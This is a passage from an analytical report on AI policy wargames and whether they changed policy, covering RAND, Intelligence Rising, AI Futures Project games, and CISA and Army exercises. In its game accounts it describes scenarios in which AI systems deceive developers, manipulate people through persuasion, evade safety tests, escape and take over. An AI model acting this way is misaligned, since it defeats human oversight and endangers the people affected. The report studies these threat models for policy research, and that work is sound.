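Adding up these games would overstate the evidence. Both of the larger syntheses include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, and they cover many of the same months, so they may count some of the same games. RAND's separate synthesis of 17 games set or held in Europe could overlap with them too.

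Faster attribution is one of several needs that recur in the reports. Players wanted it in Robot Insurgency and Societal Warfare, and *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that the players of Cyber Surprise were also unsure who had attacked them. But RAND had deliberately withheld or blurred the attacker's identity in these scenarios, so it is not surprising that players wanted a way to find out. It is more informative to look at how much their advice changed depending on who the attacker was.

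The call for governments to understand advanced AI for themselves is more convincing, because it also appears in scenarios without a mysterious attacker. In Two Moonshots, players had to decide whether the American company had really reached AGI. The report on economic impacts recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced systems rather than rely on what AI companies report about themselves. However, the same organisers designed all these games and may have built their own view of the problem into more than one.

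RAND has changed how it analyzes its exercises as the series has grown. For the economic report, notetakers filled in a standard template, an internal AI tool combined the findings, and staff then checked them for accuracy and completeness. This process makes a large collection of notes manageable and should help identify recurring themes. But a summary could easily omit a remark made by only one group, like the one about compromised telecommunications. Publishing the notes without the players' names would let other researchers look for such remarks.

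### Why the scenarios are crises

RAND considers the effects of AGI too large and uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly through laws made in advance, and expects AI policy to evolve through particular incidents that demand a response. If RAND is right, officials should prepare for such incidents. A crisis also suits a two-hour exercise, because players have to advise the president before it ends.

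Slow change seldom offers such a moment. A country may plainly be too dependent on one AI company after ten years, though officials never faced a particular day on which it became so. RAND does cover gradual problems, such as falling income-tax revenue as AI replaces workers, but the exercise format influences the remedies. Its economic report recommends emergency spending powers that would take effect once job losses passed a threshold. The report also proposes trials of shorter working weeks and a universal basic income, so the players were not confined to emergency measures. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes another RAND game, in which players act as national leaders who develop AGI and integrate it into their societies.

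In 1996, RAND explained unusually clearly why it had set its exercise in the Persian Gulf. The team had considered four scenarios, including a Chinese challenge over Taiwan and a second Mexican revolution. It chose the Gulf partly because senior participants would find the setting familiar and credible, and partly because it could reuse a structure it had already tested. Molander and colleagues also admitted to deliberately combining the most serious versions of the cyberthreats they had found. In most groups, participants came to see the threat as more serious as the exercise went on. This shows that the scenario was persuasive, but it is poor evidence of how serious the threat was, because the designers had selected the worst possibilities.

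Robot Insurgency has a similar weakness. Many players stressed preparation because they thought it might be almost impossible to respond effectively once the AI agents had spread so far. That conclusion may be correct, but the scenario left them few alternatives. If the agents had reached only three data centres, players might have been more interested in containment and less in backup systems for the whole economy.

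Organisers can also leave AI out of an exercise where it would matter. Cyber Coalition, NATO's main annual cyberdefence exercise, was run from Tallinn from 27 November to 4 December 2026. The Irish Times (2026) reports that about 1,800 people from 29 NATO members and five partner countries took part, though the title of Fakti's *NATO tests its cyber defenses with 1,300 specialists in Estonia* (2026) gives a lower figure. Earlier editions used a fictional mission, but in this one national teams defended digital versions of their own countries against ransomware, data theft and attacks on power grids and satellite communications.

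The attackers were NATO hackers, and Alan Sewell, one of the lead planners, told the Irish Times that "we don't use AI within the exercise". The planners had security and ethical concerns about using it. That same week, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, a senior NATO official, warned that AI could cut the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack on it from years to hours or even minutes. NATO does not always leave AI out of its exercises. One in Poland that June included AI-generated disinformation, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Guerre hybride* (2026).

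The director of Cyber Coalition, Commander Tony Santos, described its purpose as testing existing procedures and finding gaps. The absence of AI is more serious given that purpose, because a procedure that allows two weeks to repair a software flaw could pass a test against human attackers and fail within a day against attackers using AI. The planners could test for this without releasing an AI system. They could have the human hackers prepare their attacks beforehand and launch them at the speed the planners expect from AI, or they could announce the attacks as injects, as RAND did with a spoken briefing.

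The players of Robot Insurgency wanted to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure but could only guess whether anyone could do it in time. In Cyber Coalition, the Irish team had 18 people from ESB, the country's electricity company, and a digital version of the power grid on which the Robot Insurgency players could have tested this.

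## How do games simulate an AI race or a sudden jump in capability?

In Robot Insurgency, RAND decided beforehand how capable the rogue agents were, and nothing the players recommended could speed up or slow down the technology. That can work for a two-hour crisis discussion. But in a race game, countries and companies compete to build better AI, so somebody has to decide what each player's investment produces.

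Suppose the American team doubles its research funding while the Chinese team steals a design from an American company. The organisers have to decide who has the better system a year later, what new things it can do, and whether the other side knows about it. If they settle each case as it comes up, the players are partly exploring the organisers' opinions about AI. Written rules contain opinions too, but players can read them and object to them.

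### From free play to a technology tree

Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race between states and companies, has used both approaches. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes its development over two years and more than 30 events. In the early versions, players picked their own roles and could attempt anything they had time for. A facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using a random number generator, so the outcome depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model".

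In one of these games, three players led the United States, China and the European Union until 2035. By then unemployment had reached 17.1 per cent, a universal basic income kept most people content, and China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. AGI also existed, and sources in the game were between 25 and 75 per cent confident that it was safe. An analyst would struggle to tell which of these outcomes resulted from the players' decisions and which reflected what the facilitator thought likely. Free play covered many topics, but Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns across the games.

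They therefore designed a more structured version for eight players in four pairs:

- the US president and secretary of defense
- the Chinese president and minister of national defence
- the chief executive and the head of the AI laboratory at Alphabet, Google's parent company
- the holders of the same two posts at Tencent, the Chinese technology company

In each turn, the players negotiate and then choose private and public actions. Each organisation has a limited amount of AI "talent", which it can assign to research or to products. Research follows a technology tree, a chart on which players must achieve earlier technologies before attempting later ones. A player rolls one die for each unit of talent assigned to a project, so assigning more talent improves the odds but doesn't guarantee success. Each new technology unlocks products and capabilities, which change other quantities in the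 game, including a measure of global instability called "world chaos".

Players can do research in public or in secret, which makes them wonder what their rivals are hiding. At the start of the next turn, the facilitator announces how the world has changed and privately tells each team any results that only it should know. At the debrief, the facilitator reveals everything that was hidden, and players record any rulings they disagreed with.

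Players are supposed to act realistically but without too much caution. As a rule of thumb, about one action in ten should be something the player thinks the real person would have only a 10 per cent chance of doing. The early games typically ran for four to eight turns of one or two years each. A typical session lasts about four hours and has four to 12 players, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Doctoral students in AI and staff at leading AI laboratories have played the game.

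### How much the dice decide

A small change to rules like these can determine whether advanced AI appears in the game at all. Imagine a simplified version in which a company has to achieve five technologies in order, can attempt one per turn, and succeeds if at least one of its dice shows a high enough number. The game lasts eight turns. The company's chance of completing the tree depends on how many dice it rolls and on what the designers count as a success:

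| Dice rolled each turn | Success on a six | Success on a five or six |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 49% |
| 4 | 40% | 95% |
| 8 | 91% | Over 99% |

If fives count as well as sixes, a company with four dice gains slightly more than it would by doubling its talent. A policymaker who watched several games under this easier rule would see AGI as almost inevitable, though the players had done nothing to make it so. If only sixes count, the same strategies would usually fail. Nobody knows the real odds, so designers have to choose a rule, but they can run the game under both and see which of the players' problems occur either way.

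Research on role play offers some support for the way these games simulate people's decisions. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people tried to predict decisions in real conflicts. People who only imagined themselves in another person's position made terrible forecasts, even when they were experts. Groups who acted out the roles and interacted with one another were much more accurate. These results are a reason to take seriously how a player acting as president responds to a Chinese breakthrough, but they don't make it more likely that the breakthrough would happen in the year the game assigns to it.

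### What facilitators saw in 43 games

Facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years and looked for patterns in the play. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often turned to international agreements, but these were hard to maintain. Governments and companies had trouble aligning their interests. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team could lose its lead to theft or sabotage. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of AI development.

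In one game, China's dice rolls failed in the first two rounds, but its heavy investment kept bringing benefits and gave it a powerful advantage in cyber operations. The United States spent six years working towards an agreement to stop most work on more capable AI and focus on safety. All the major players eventually signed, but the early agreement had no arbiter, gave governments no assurance of oversight, and left out AI companies that nobody was playing. Meanwhile, Chinese posturing near Taiwan had led to a severe conflict in the South China Sea.

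The evidence for these patterns comes mainly from the facilitators' experience of the games. They had seen far more play than any participant, but they had also briefed the players and ruled on their actions, and they may remember the themes they expected to see. Some themes also follow from the design, since a game that rewards cyber capabilities and lets players work in secret will make cybersecurity important. The weakness of the agreements is more interesting because the players wrote the terms and could have given their treaty an arbiter.

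### One player for all the AI systems

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, runs a faster game with fewer formal rules. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, its executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, described the game in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. By then, the group had run it about 100 times.

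The standard game starts a few months before AI companies automate AI research, which the scenario sets in 2027 or, in other versions, 2028, 2029 or 2030. Participants play governments, AI companies and other groups, and act as they think those groups realistically would. A game usually covers about a year of the scenario in six or seven turns. The facilitator judges what the participants' actions achieve.

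One person plays the AI systems. In some games this player draws the AI's goals from a set including goals its developers would want, goals they would not, and mixtures of the two. Kokotajlo also describes games in which the AI player decided whether the systems were aligned, meaning they had the goals their developers intended. Intelligence Rising's original eight roles did not include an AI player, which suited a game about the people competing to build AI, but a game needs someone to make the AI systems' decisions once they can deceive their developers or bargain with governments.

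A single player can represent only a few kinds of AI at once. After one game, a critic objected that the real world would contain thousands or millions of systems with separate goals. The organisers replied that computing power would be very unevenly distributed. In that game, the five largest groups of AI systems controlled roughly 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so the player could concentrate on them. That is a sensible simplification if a few companies stay so far ahead, but the game can't show that they will, because it assumes it.

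RAND's Tsunami continues to the stage when national leaders have to integrate AGI into their societies, which the AI Futures game seldom has time to reach. Simulating that stage requires assumptions about how fast employers replace workers and how voters react, as well as about technical progress.

### The clock and the AI's goals

Most standard AI Futures games end with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. By then, governments and companies trying to beat one another have put it in charge of more and more. Whether this ends in disaster depends largely on the AI player's goals. Misaligned systems often take over, while with aligned systems people are fine, at least until they start fighting over who controls the AI.

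The frequency of AI takeovers in these games is therefore poor evidence of how likely a real takeover is. The games usually resemble *AI 2027*, but this adds little evidence because they start from that scenario or something like it, and the group ran some of them while researching the forecast.

The human players' behaviour is more informative, because the designers did not choose it. In one game, the AI systems at several companies warned that they didn't think they could align the next generation, and recommended a pause. The chief executives told them to go faster, because otherwise a rival would win. In several other games, the United States and China suddenly agreed to shut down their data centres, often after an AI had escaped, but usually too late.

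Kokotajlo takes the shutdowns as a sign that governments may accept radical measures once events become frightening enough. The games show that players can see the appeal of such a deal, but they are weaker evidence that a president would sign it, because players can switch off the world's data centres without losing money or facing angry voters.

Three or four games ended in almost the same position. Most countries had joined an agreement to shut down AI development and restart it slowly. The United States, China or both were secretly running a small project on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI was moving between collections of laptops to avoid the police. Time ran out before anyone knew who would win. Since the organisers did not plan this ending, it would make a good starting point for another game.

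The pace of the game also affects which policies seem possible. The six years of diplomacy in the Intelligence Rising game above took at most six turns. In the AI Futures game, the same talks would last several times longer than the whole period the game covers. If a player concludes from the first game that treaties can work and from the second that they come too late, the difference may come only from how many months the designers allowed before superintelligence.

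Rulings made during play raise a similar difficulty. One participant in the AI Futures exercise came away thinking that AI could take over by persuasion before it became superhuman in other respects. In that game, everyone with power needed AI advisers, and the AI systems exploited conflicts between people. People under the AI's influence could even rewrite the document that set out how the AI should behave. But the participant was unsure that real systems would be as persuasive. Persuasion succeeded in the game because somebody ruled that it would, so players could explore the consequences of that assumption, but the game provided no evidence for it.

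### A cautious America and a cautious China

The same participant had played two variants that changed which government took the danger seriously. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the participant expects it to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent government, and it also considered American dominance in AI unacceptable. The companies, Europe and the other players behaved as people would expect, and the AI systems won easily.

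The participant attributed this to the two governments' very different bargaining positions. If talks failed, the United States could carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. In the first game, China was therefore glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. It couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, it was China that wanted a pause, and it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that were not worried about losing control.

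This account is plausible and matters for policy because it suggests that Chinese caution can't make up for a lack of American caution. But the late start may also have contributed to the result, since the China game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to build a coalition or catch up in computing power. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, and wanted to see whether it could win by pushing for a deal early.

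The AI's goals may also have differed between the games. In the China game, the AI sought power but observed some ethical limits. American companies' safety tests missed this because they mostly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which that AI would have avoided anyway. Because the games differ in so many respects, comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The organisers could learn more by giving the AI the same goals in both games and starting the China game two years earlier.

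### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project also tests policies without players. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo argue that anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible, detailed story in which it makes the world better. They think many proposals would fail at this stage, either because they contain little beyond appealing words or because they don't affect the most dangerous part of the story.

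Turner and Kokotajlo give the example of a law making AI companies strictly liable for harm. They imagine a company whose internal AI has made its research 50 times faster, but which doesn't know whether the AI is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company can continue and risk losing control of the AI, or stop and lose its lead. A liability law might have prevented some careless product releases earlier, but it would not get the company out of this dilemma. They accept that such a law could still be useful as part of a larger package, or against other dangers such as deliberate misuse.

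Writers using the method should keep asking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already taken the actions that best serve their interests given what others are doing. A story in which two rivals sign a pause and then obey it fails this test if either could gain by cheating. Exercises can help because a writer may forget to have China look for a loophole, but a person playing China has good reason to look for one. Turner and Kokotajlo give this as one reason their own exercise is useful. An exercise helps only to the extent that its players understand the real actors, who may be confused, uncoordinated or driven by pride.

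The AI Futures Project revised one of its own proposals while writing a story in which the United States and China paused AI development. The team realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. They went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop it, and the group says this also changed its current policy priorities. This is a clear case of revision, but the team found the problem by writing rather than by playing a game.

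Detailed stories have a drawback that wargames share. People tend to judge an event more likely once they can picture it, so a team that has spent months on one future may come to believe in it too much. Turner and Kokotajlo think this may be the biggest risk of the method, and recommend writing several scenarios with different starting conditions.

### Did exercises shape Plan A?

The story about the pause became *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy proposal that the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026 after about a year of work. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. Nearly all research on advanced AI becomes public, many companies and countries catch up with the leaders, and new data centres are built so that a rival can destroy them if the deal collapses. Each country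 regulates its own companies while the others watch.

About ten of the group's roughly 100 exercises started from something like this plan. The organisers told the players that the United States and China had expressed interest in a deal and informally shaken hands on it. The players had to work out the terms and decide whether to go through with the deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these games went much better on average than the standard ones.

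The organisers had supplied the agreement, so the better results can't show that Washington and Beijing would reach one. The written scenario makes a similar assumption. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. The blogger Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a stress test cannot assume the political change the policy depends on.

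The objection is right that Plan A is unlikely to be politically feasible. Plan A's own estimates of the chance that it happens run from 3 to 15 per cent. But governments that did want a deal would still need to know which terms would hold, and a game can explore that by assuming they have already agreed to one.

The games that end badly are the most useful for revising policy. In one game, the players limited the computing power available for AI development without checking what companies did with it. They kept tightening the limit, so few people could work with advanced systems and the AI could not help with safety research. A few years later they were hardly any safer. A new administration removed the restrictions, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice. In another game the AI was aligned, but the US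 president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader Xi Jinping.

The first failure is relevant to a dispute over Plan A. Kokotajlo wanted total transparency about AI research, while some of his coauthors thought more ordinary auditing would probably be enough. The game illustrates the danger of having no information, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because auditors would have given the players some information. The group would need to play the deal again with ordinary auditing and see whether it broke down in the same way.

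There is no public evidence that any of these games changed Plan A. The announcement does not mention exercises, and in late July Kokotajlo described the game with the computing limits as recent, so it may have taken place after publication. Plan A does address secret projects, which appeared in several standard games. It assumes that each side could hide about 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculates that a hidden project would need more than ten years to become decisive. The games may have drawn attention to this problem, but anyone designing an arms-control agreement would have thought about cheating.

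Kokotajlo has one major change in mind. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own AI companies first and then ask China to do the same, which would make the offer more credible and bring some benefits immediately. When 80,000 Hours asked what had persuaded him, he mostly credited feedback from a variety of people. According to Hamamoto (2026) in *What Is AI 2040?*, the group published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August.

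The AI Futures Project is well placed to do better because it both runs the exercises and controls the text of Plan A, so it can correct a clause that fails in play without a minister's permission. It already keeps a public log of changes to the plan, with updates as late as 23 September, and could note in the log which changes came from a game.

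## Have AI exercises changed any policy?

Governments seldom publish a change log like the one for Plan A, so outsiders have to compare what officials decided before an exercise with what they wrote or funded afterwards.

Suppose an agency's draft playbook, dated 1 September, tells AI companies to report attacks by email. In an October exercise, a company's email goes unread for three hours. The final playbook, dated 1 December, gives a telephone number that somebody answers at night. The two versions and the notes from the exercise would be strong evidence that the exercise changed the playbook. That evidence would be much weaker if a staff memo from August had already recommended the telephone number. The exercise might still deserve some credit if officials had ignored the memo until they saw the delay, but proving that would take further evidence, such as the minutes of the meeting where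 they agreed to the change.

No government exercise on AI appears to have left a public record this complete. The evidence is mostly press releases in which an agency mentions the exercise and the document together and leaves readers to infer the connection.

### A playbook with a publication date

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect US civilian networks and critical infrastructure. On 13 June 2024 it ran the federal government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. CISA announced the next day that more than 50 AI experts had taken part in the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and from the FBI, the National Security Agency and other departments. Cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand sent observers,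 according to CyberScoop (2024).

The players faced an attack on a system that used AI and worked through how companies and agencies would share information and respond together. CISA did not release the details of the incident at the time, but later put its exercise scenarios online for other organisations to run.

CISA had already decided to write a playbook. In its announcement, CISA gave the playbook's title and promised to publish it by the end of the year. The exercise therefore can't be the reason the playbook exists, although it could have changed its contents.

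Participants' accounts of the first exercise contain little that a drafter would have needed a simulation to learn. *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises*, from the network equipment company Cisco, lists several lessons, including that effective information sharing is critical and that the security of the AI supply chain is extremely important. These resemble the finding about cyber that annoyed Jon Compton at the Pentagon. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, described something more useful in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Rehearsing the response had helped the agency work out whom to contact at each company when an AI incident happens, and had helped the companies do the same.

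The second exercise, which Scale AI hosted later in 2024, was a much better test. CISA had a draft by then, and *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the agency tried it out on AI companies and on critical infrastructure operators adopting AI. CISA was both the sponsor and the policy owner, and it had a text to amend and a deadline. The public description of the exercise lacks only the hardest of the four marks of a revision exercise, a result that would have counted against the draft.

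CISA published the playbook in mid-January 2025, days before the change of administration. Jen Easterly, then its director, credited about 150 specialists who had taken part in the two exercises, and CISA said the scenarios had helped refine the text. Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA’s JCDC AI Efforts* credited the second exercise with making the playbook practical. The exercises probably had some effect, since it would be odd to show a draft to so many specialists and change nothing. But neither CISA nor Cisco identifies a passage that changed. Without the earlier draft, an outsider can't tell whether the players redesigned the reporting procedure or only edited its wording.

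The published playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and weaknesses, and what CISA may do with that information. The policy change is a new playbook that works within existing powers and that no company has to follow.

### After publication

Easterly promised regular updates, and CISA called the playbook a "living document". Nearly two years later, the agency does not appear to have published a revised version.

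The clearest sign that the CISA playbook was later used is a definition in a presentation from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes widely used technical guidance. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), by NIST computer scientist Alex Nelson, covers possible changes to the institute's advice on cybersecurity incidents and uses a working definition "shared with CISA playbook". It is unclear from this wording whether NIST took the definition from CISA or both took it from another source. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation for a workshop on the same subject, lists existing resources, including a Japanese guide, but omits the playbook.

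The definition covers incidents in which an AI system is the victim. According to Nelson's slides, it excludes AI that helps an attacker deceive people, for example by writing more convincing phishing messages. Yet Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios that players in the first exercise had speculated about future methods of attack that used AI. If Nelson has described the playbook correctly, this discussion did not widen its definition. By 2026, attackers who use AI were the main worry.

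CISA is also less able to revise the playbook now than when it wrote it. It has about 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House has left the agency out of its public discussion of the new task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators, which is the kind of cooperation the playbook was written to support.

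ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* reports that the agency plans to modernise its exercises and to start reviewing its core services within 60 days of the strategy's release. That review could easily include a playbook that explains one of those services, which may create an opportunity to revise it.

### The Army's exercises with industry

In September 2025, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll invited technology executives to the Pentagon for a tabletop exercise. The Army counted about 15 chief executives, while Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026) reported roughly 20 executives. Army officials presented classified scenarios and asked the companies how they would deal with the problems in them. Many involved decisions in a large war, where units far from headquarters would have poor data connections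 or none.

The Army then launched Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence). One team is building a "model armory", from which soldiers can request AI tools for a mission. Another is automating parts of the Army's budget process. The rest of the project is on a digital model of the industrial base that would help manage supplies. By April 2026, about 11 companies were deeply involved.

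The results so far are more tangible than CISA's, though they are not quite what the scenarios were about. The budget team found that much of the Army's data sat in old, separate systems that AI could not reach. It moved databases to the cloud and closed some of those systems, which Deputy Under Secretary David Fitzgerald said had already saved several million dollars. The Army was retiring 33 more and merging another 12, and Fitzgerald expected to save nearly $100 million in fiscal 2026 and about $70 million in 2027. The armory was less advanced. webAI (2026), one of the companies, described the system as still in development when it announced in March that it had joined the team.

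ARIA probably counts as new resources, the last item on the scale, because a senior official set up a programme and assigned people to it. There is no sign that Congress provided money for it, and Fitzgerald described the work as largely paying for itself.

Both the Army and its partners say that the exercise launched the project, and the order of events fits. But Driscoll had called the executives together to support AI initiatives that the Army was already pushing. The exercise may have determined which companies joined and which projects came first, after the Army had decided to adopt AI quickly. A list of the Army's planned AI projects from August 2025 would help to show what the exercise changed. The savings are particularly weak evidence for the exercise's influence, since Fitzgerald called them a side benefit of cleaning up the data, and an auditor could have recommended closing the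 same systems.

The second exercise, on 27 April 2026, was narrower and dealt only with cyber defense. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day event with 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, helped design and moderate it. In the scenario, set during a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapted faster than human defenders could respond. The players had to identify existing AI tools that would help.

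This scenario was very unlikely to lead to the conclusion that the Army needed fewer AI tools, because it assumed that people were too slow. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, also told participants, "We are not here to develop new requirements from scratch". The exercise could still show what made the tools hard to use. Its organisers asked about gaps in policy as well as technical problems, such as networks that mix old and new equipment.

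Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, took away 19 items for reflection and improvement, none of them a specific product. The Army also said that it intended to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days, using its existing rapid-prototyping powers. The 90-day period, counted from the exercise, ended on 26 July. The Army's announcement does not list the 19 items or name any pilot, so outsiders do not know which results to look for.

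The pilots would also be a poor measure of what Eubank learned. If the 19 items concern questions like who may approve a new tool, the Army could finish every pilot on time without addressing any of the items. Congress would learn more from a list of the items and the office responsible for each than from a software demonstration.

### A workshop in Ottawa and a crisis in Congress

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a one-day meeting in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the group discussed five futures for 2030. In one, AI had barely improved. In another, it was powerful and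 mostly under its users' control, but society had become vulnerable to its failures. The other three involved artificial superintelligence: several controllable systems in competition, one controllable system, or one or more systems that nobody could control.

The main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. This may be good advice, but it came largely from the organisers, who chose the scenarios to bring out neglected dangers and sent participants a background paper in advance. The report also combines the discussion with existing literature. It would be more informative to know whether any official arrived thinking that superintelligence was irrelevant to Canadian security and left with a different view. This is hard to find out because the workshop's confidentiality rule forbids anyone to reveal who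 said what.

The recommendations also have no obvious recipient, since Cass-Beggs and da Mota address them to governments in general. Participants suggested, for example, that governments prevent anyone from developing AGI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable, which the Privy Council Office could not arrange by amending a document. The report came out in 2026, at least nine months after the workshop. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that AGI could be only one or two years away. If they are right, the delay may have used up much of the time available.

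Members of Congress have more direct control over laws and budgets. In July 2026, members and staff of the House committees on homeland security and China took part in a simulation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the scenario, as described in SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*, China holds a military exercise around Taiwan in 2027, and suspected Chinese hackers then attack American ports, freight railways and airports to delay the movement of troops and supplies. Some of the attacks use AI to steal passwords or spread false information, while others feed hidden instructions to AI systems that Americans rely on.

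The players had to decide which networks to defend first, how to work with the private companies that run them, and whether their response might escalate the crisis, but they were not testing a bill. If one of the committees later proposes new funding for port security, the simulation could be part of the reason, but so could ordinary intelligence briefings about Chinese hackers already inside American infrastructure.

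### The G7 plans to revise its manuals

In October 2026 the G7 finance ministers agreed to hold tabletop exercises on cyberattacks that use frontier AI. A Japanese finance ministry official said that the exercises would test how well existing protocols work and that the authorities would use the results to revise their manuals, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. This is a more explicit commitment to revision than the Army or the Ottawa organisers made, but the G7 had apparently not held any of the exercises by early December.

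Someone familiar with the talks compared the plan to testing pilots in a flight simulator, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Financial Times. The comparison is slightly worrying because it suggests a rehearsal of existing procedures, since an airline testing a pilot usually takes the emergency checklist as given. Possible scenarios include an ordinary cyberattack that AI makes more powerful and an attack on the infrastructure that AI depends on, and the two might require different checklists.

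The G7 has some practice in following up its exercises. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2024) ran one on 17 April 2024, in which 23 financial authorities and some private companies responded to a simulated large cyberattack on all seven countries. In *G7 2026 CROSS BORDER COORDINATION EXERCISE (CBCE)* (2026), the group reports that its next major exercise, on 18 May 2026, tested improvements identified in earlier simulations and workshops. FEMA recommends this kind of retest, but governments often skip it. The group evidently kept a record of the improvements but did not name them, so it is impossible to judge how much they mattered.

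Two years passed between those exercises. The group has since adopted a strategy to hold them more often, which is a documented change in how it prepares, though not in how it would respond. Shorter intervals would matter even more for AI exercises, because an authority that finds a fault in its manual in 2027 and tests the correction in 2029 would probably be testing it against an obsolete attack.

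| Exercise | Documented result | Level of change |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, two in 2024 | Voluntary playbook, January 2025 | New playbook, planned before the exercises |
| Ottawa, March 2025 | Public report, 2026 | Beliefs, if any |
| Army, September 2025 | Project ARIA | New resources, for an existing push towards AI |
| Army, April 2026 | 19 items; pilots planned within 90 days | Not known |
| Congress, July 2026 | None known | Beliefs, if any |
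| G7 finance ministries, agreed October 2026 | None yet | Amended manuals intended |

### Real events moved faster

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. On 21 May CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that a month and a half earlier "everybody around here started talking about" how quickly attackers could find and exploit flaws. He said the agency would have to change how it managed vulnerabilities because traditional methods could not keep up. Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts* (2026) also reports that the White House budget office had issued a memo changing the security data federal agencies must log. The memo cited attackers' use of automation and AI.

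CISA's playbook took seven months from the first exercise to publication. The logging memo was binding on agencies, so it ranks higher on the scale, as an amended rule.

However, crediting Mythos with these changes requires the same standard of evidence as crediting an exercise. The memo described a growing threat from automated attacks, which officials had known about for years, and staff may have started drafting it before April. The National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the United States and its allies also released guidance on AI agents around the beginning of May. Several governments had to agree on that text, so they had probably done most of the work before they heard of Mythos. Andersen's remarks are better evidence because he described how people's thinking had changed and roughly when, but a change of mind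 is the first item on the scale.

Mythos seems to have had a similar effect in Congress. Representatives Don Bacon and James Walkinshaw have urged their colleagues to restore CISA's capabilities, and MeriTalk notes that policymakers increasingly cite the model as evidence that AI is changing cyberattacks. Any later increase in CISA's budget would therefore be hard to trace to the July simulation.

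Real events led to the G7's exercises. The ministers acted amid concern that advanced models were finding flaws faster than banks could repair them. LB.ua reports that attackers had exploited a flaw by the day it was publicly disclosed in more than 70 per cent of cases in 2026, compared with about 20 per cent in 2018. The G7 could shorten any repair deadlines in its manuals without waiting for an exercise.

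The largest revision now in progress began with the federal AI Action Plan, not with an exercise or an attack. The plan told NIST to work on AI incident response, and NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants. The participants, who deal with AI systems, warned that automated attacks and failures of AI agents might unfold too quickly for human responders, much as the Army's scenario had assumed. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will now update its main guide to cybersecurity incidents.

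Tabletop exercises are among the methods NIST may use later, and one would be a good way to test how it plans to divide AI incidents. It is considering a Part A for cyberattacks on AI systems and a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended behaviour. In an exercise, an AI agent could begin deleting a hospital's records before anyone knows whether it has been hacked or has malfunctioned. Half the players could follow Part A and the other half Part B. If the two parts gave conflicting instructions about whether to switch the agent off, NIST would know what to rewrite before a real incident.

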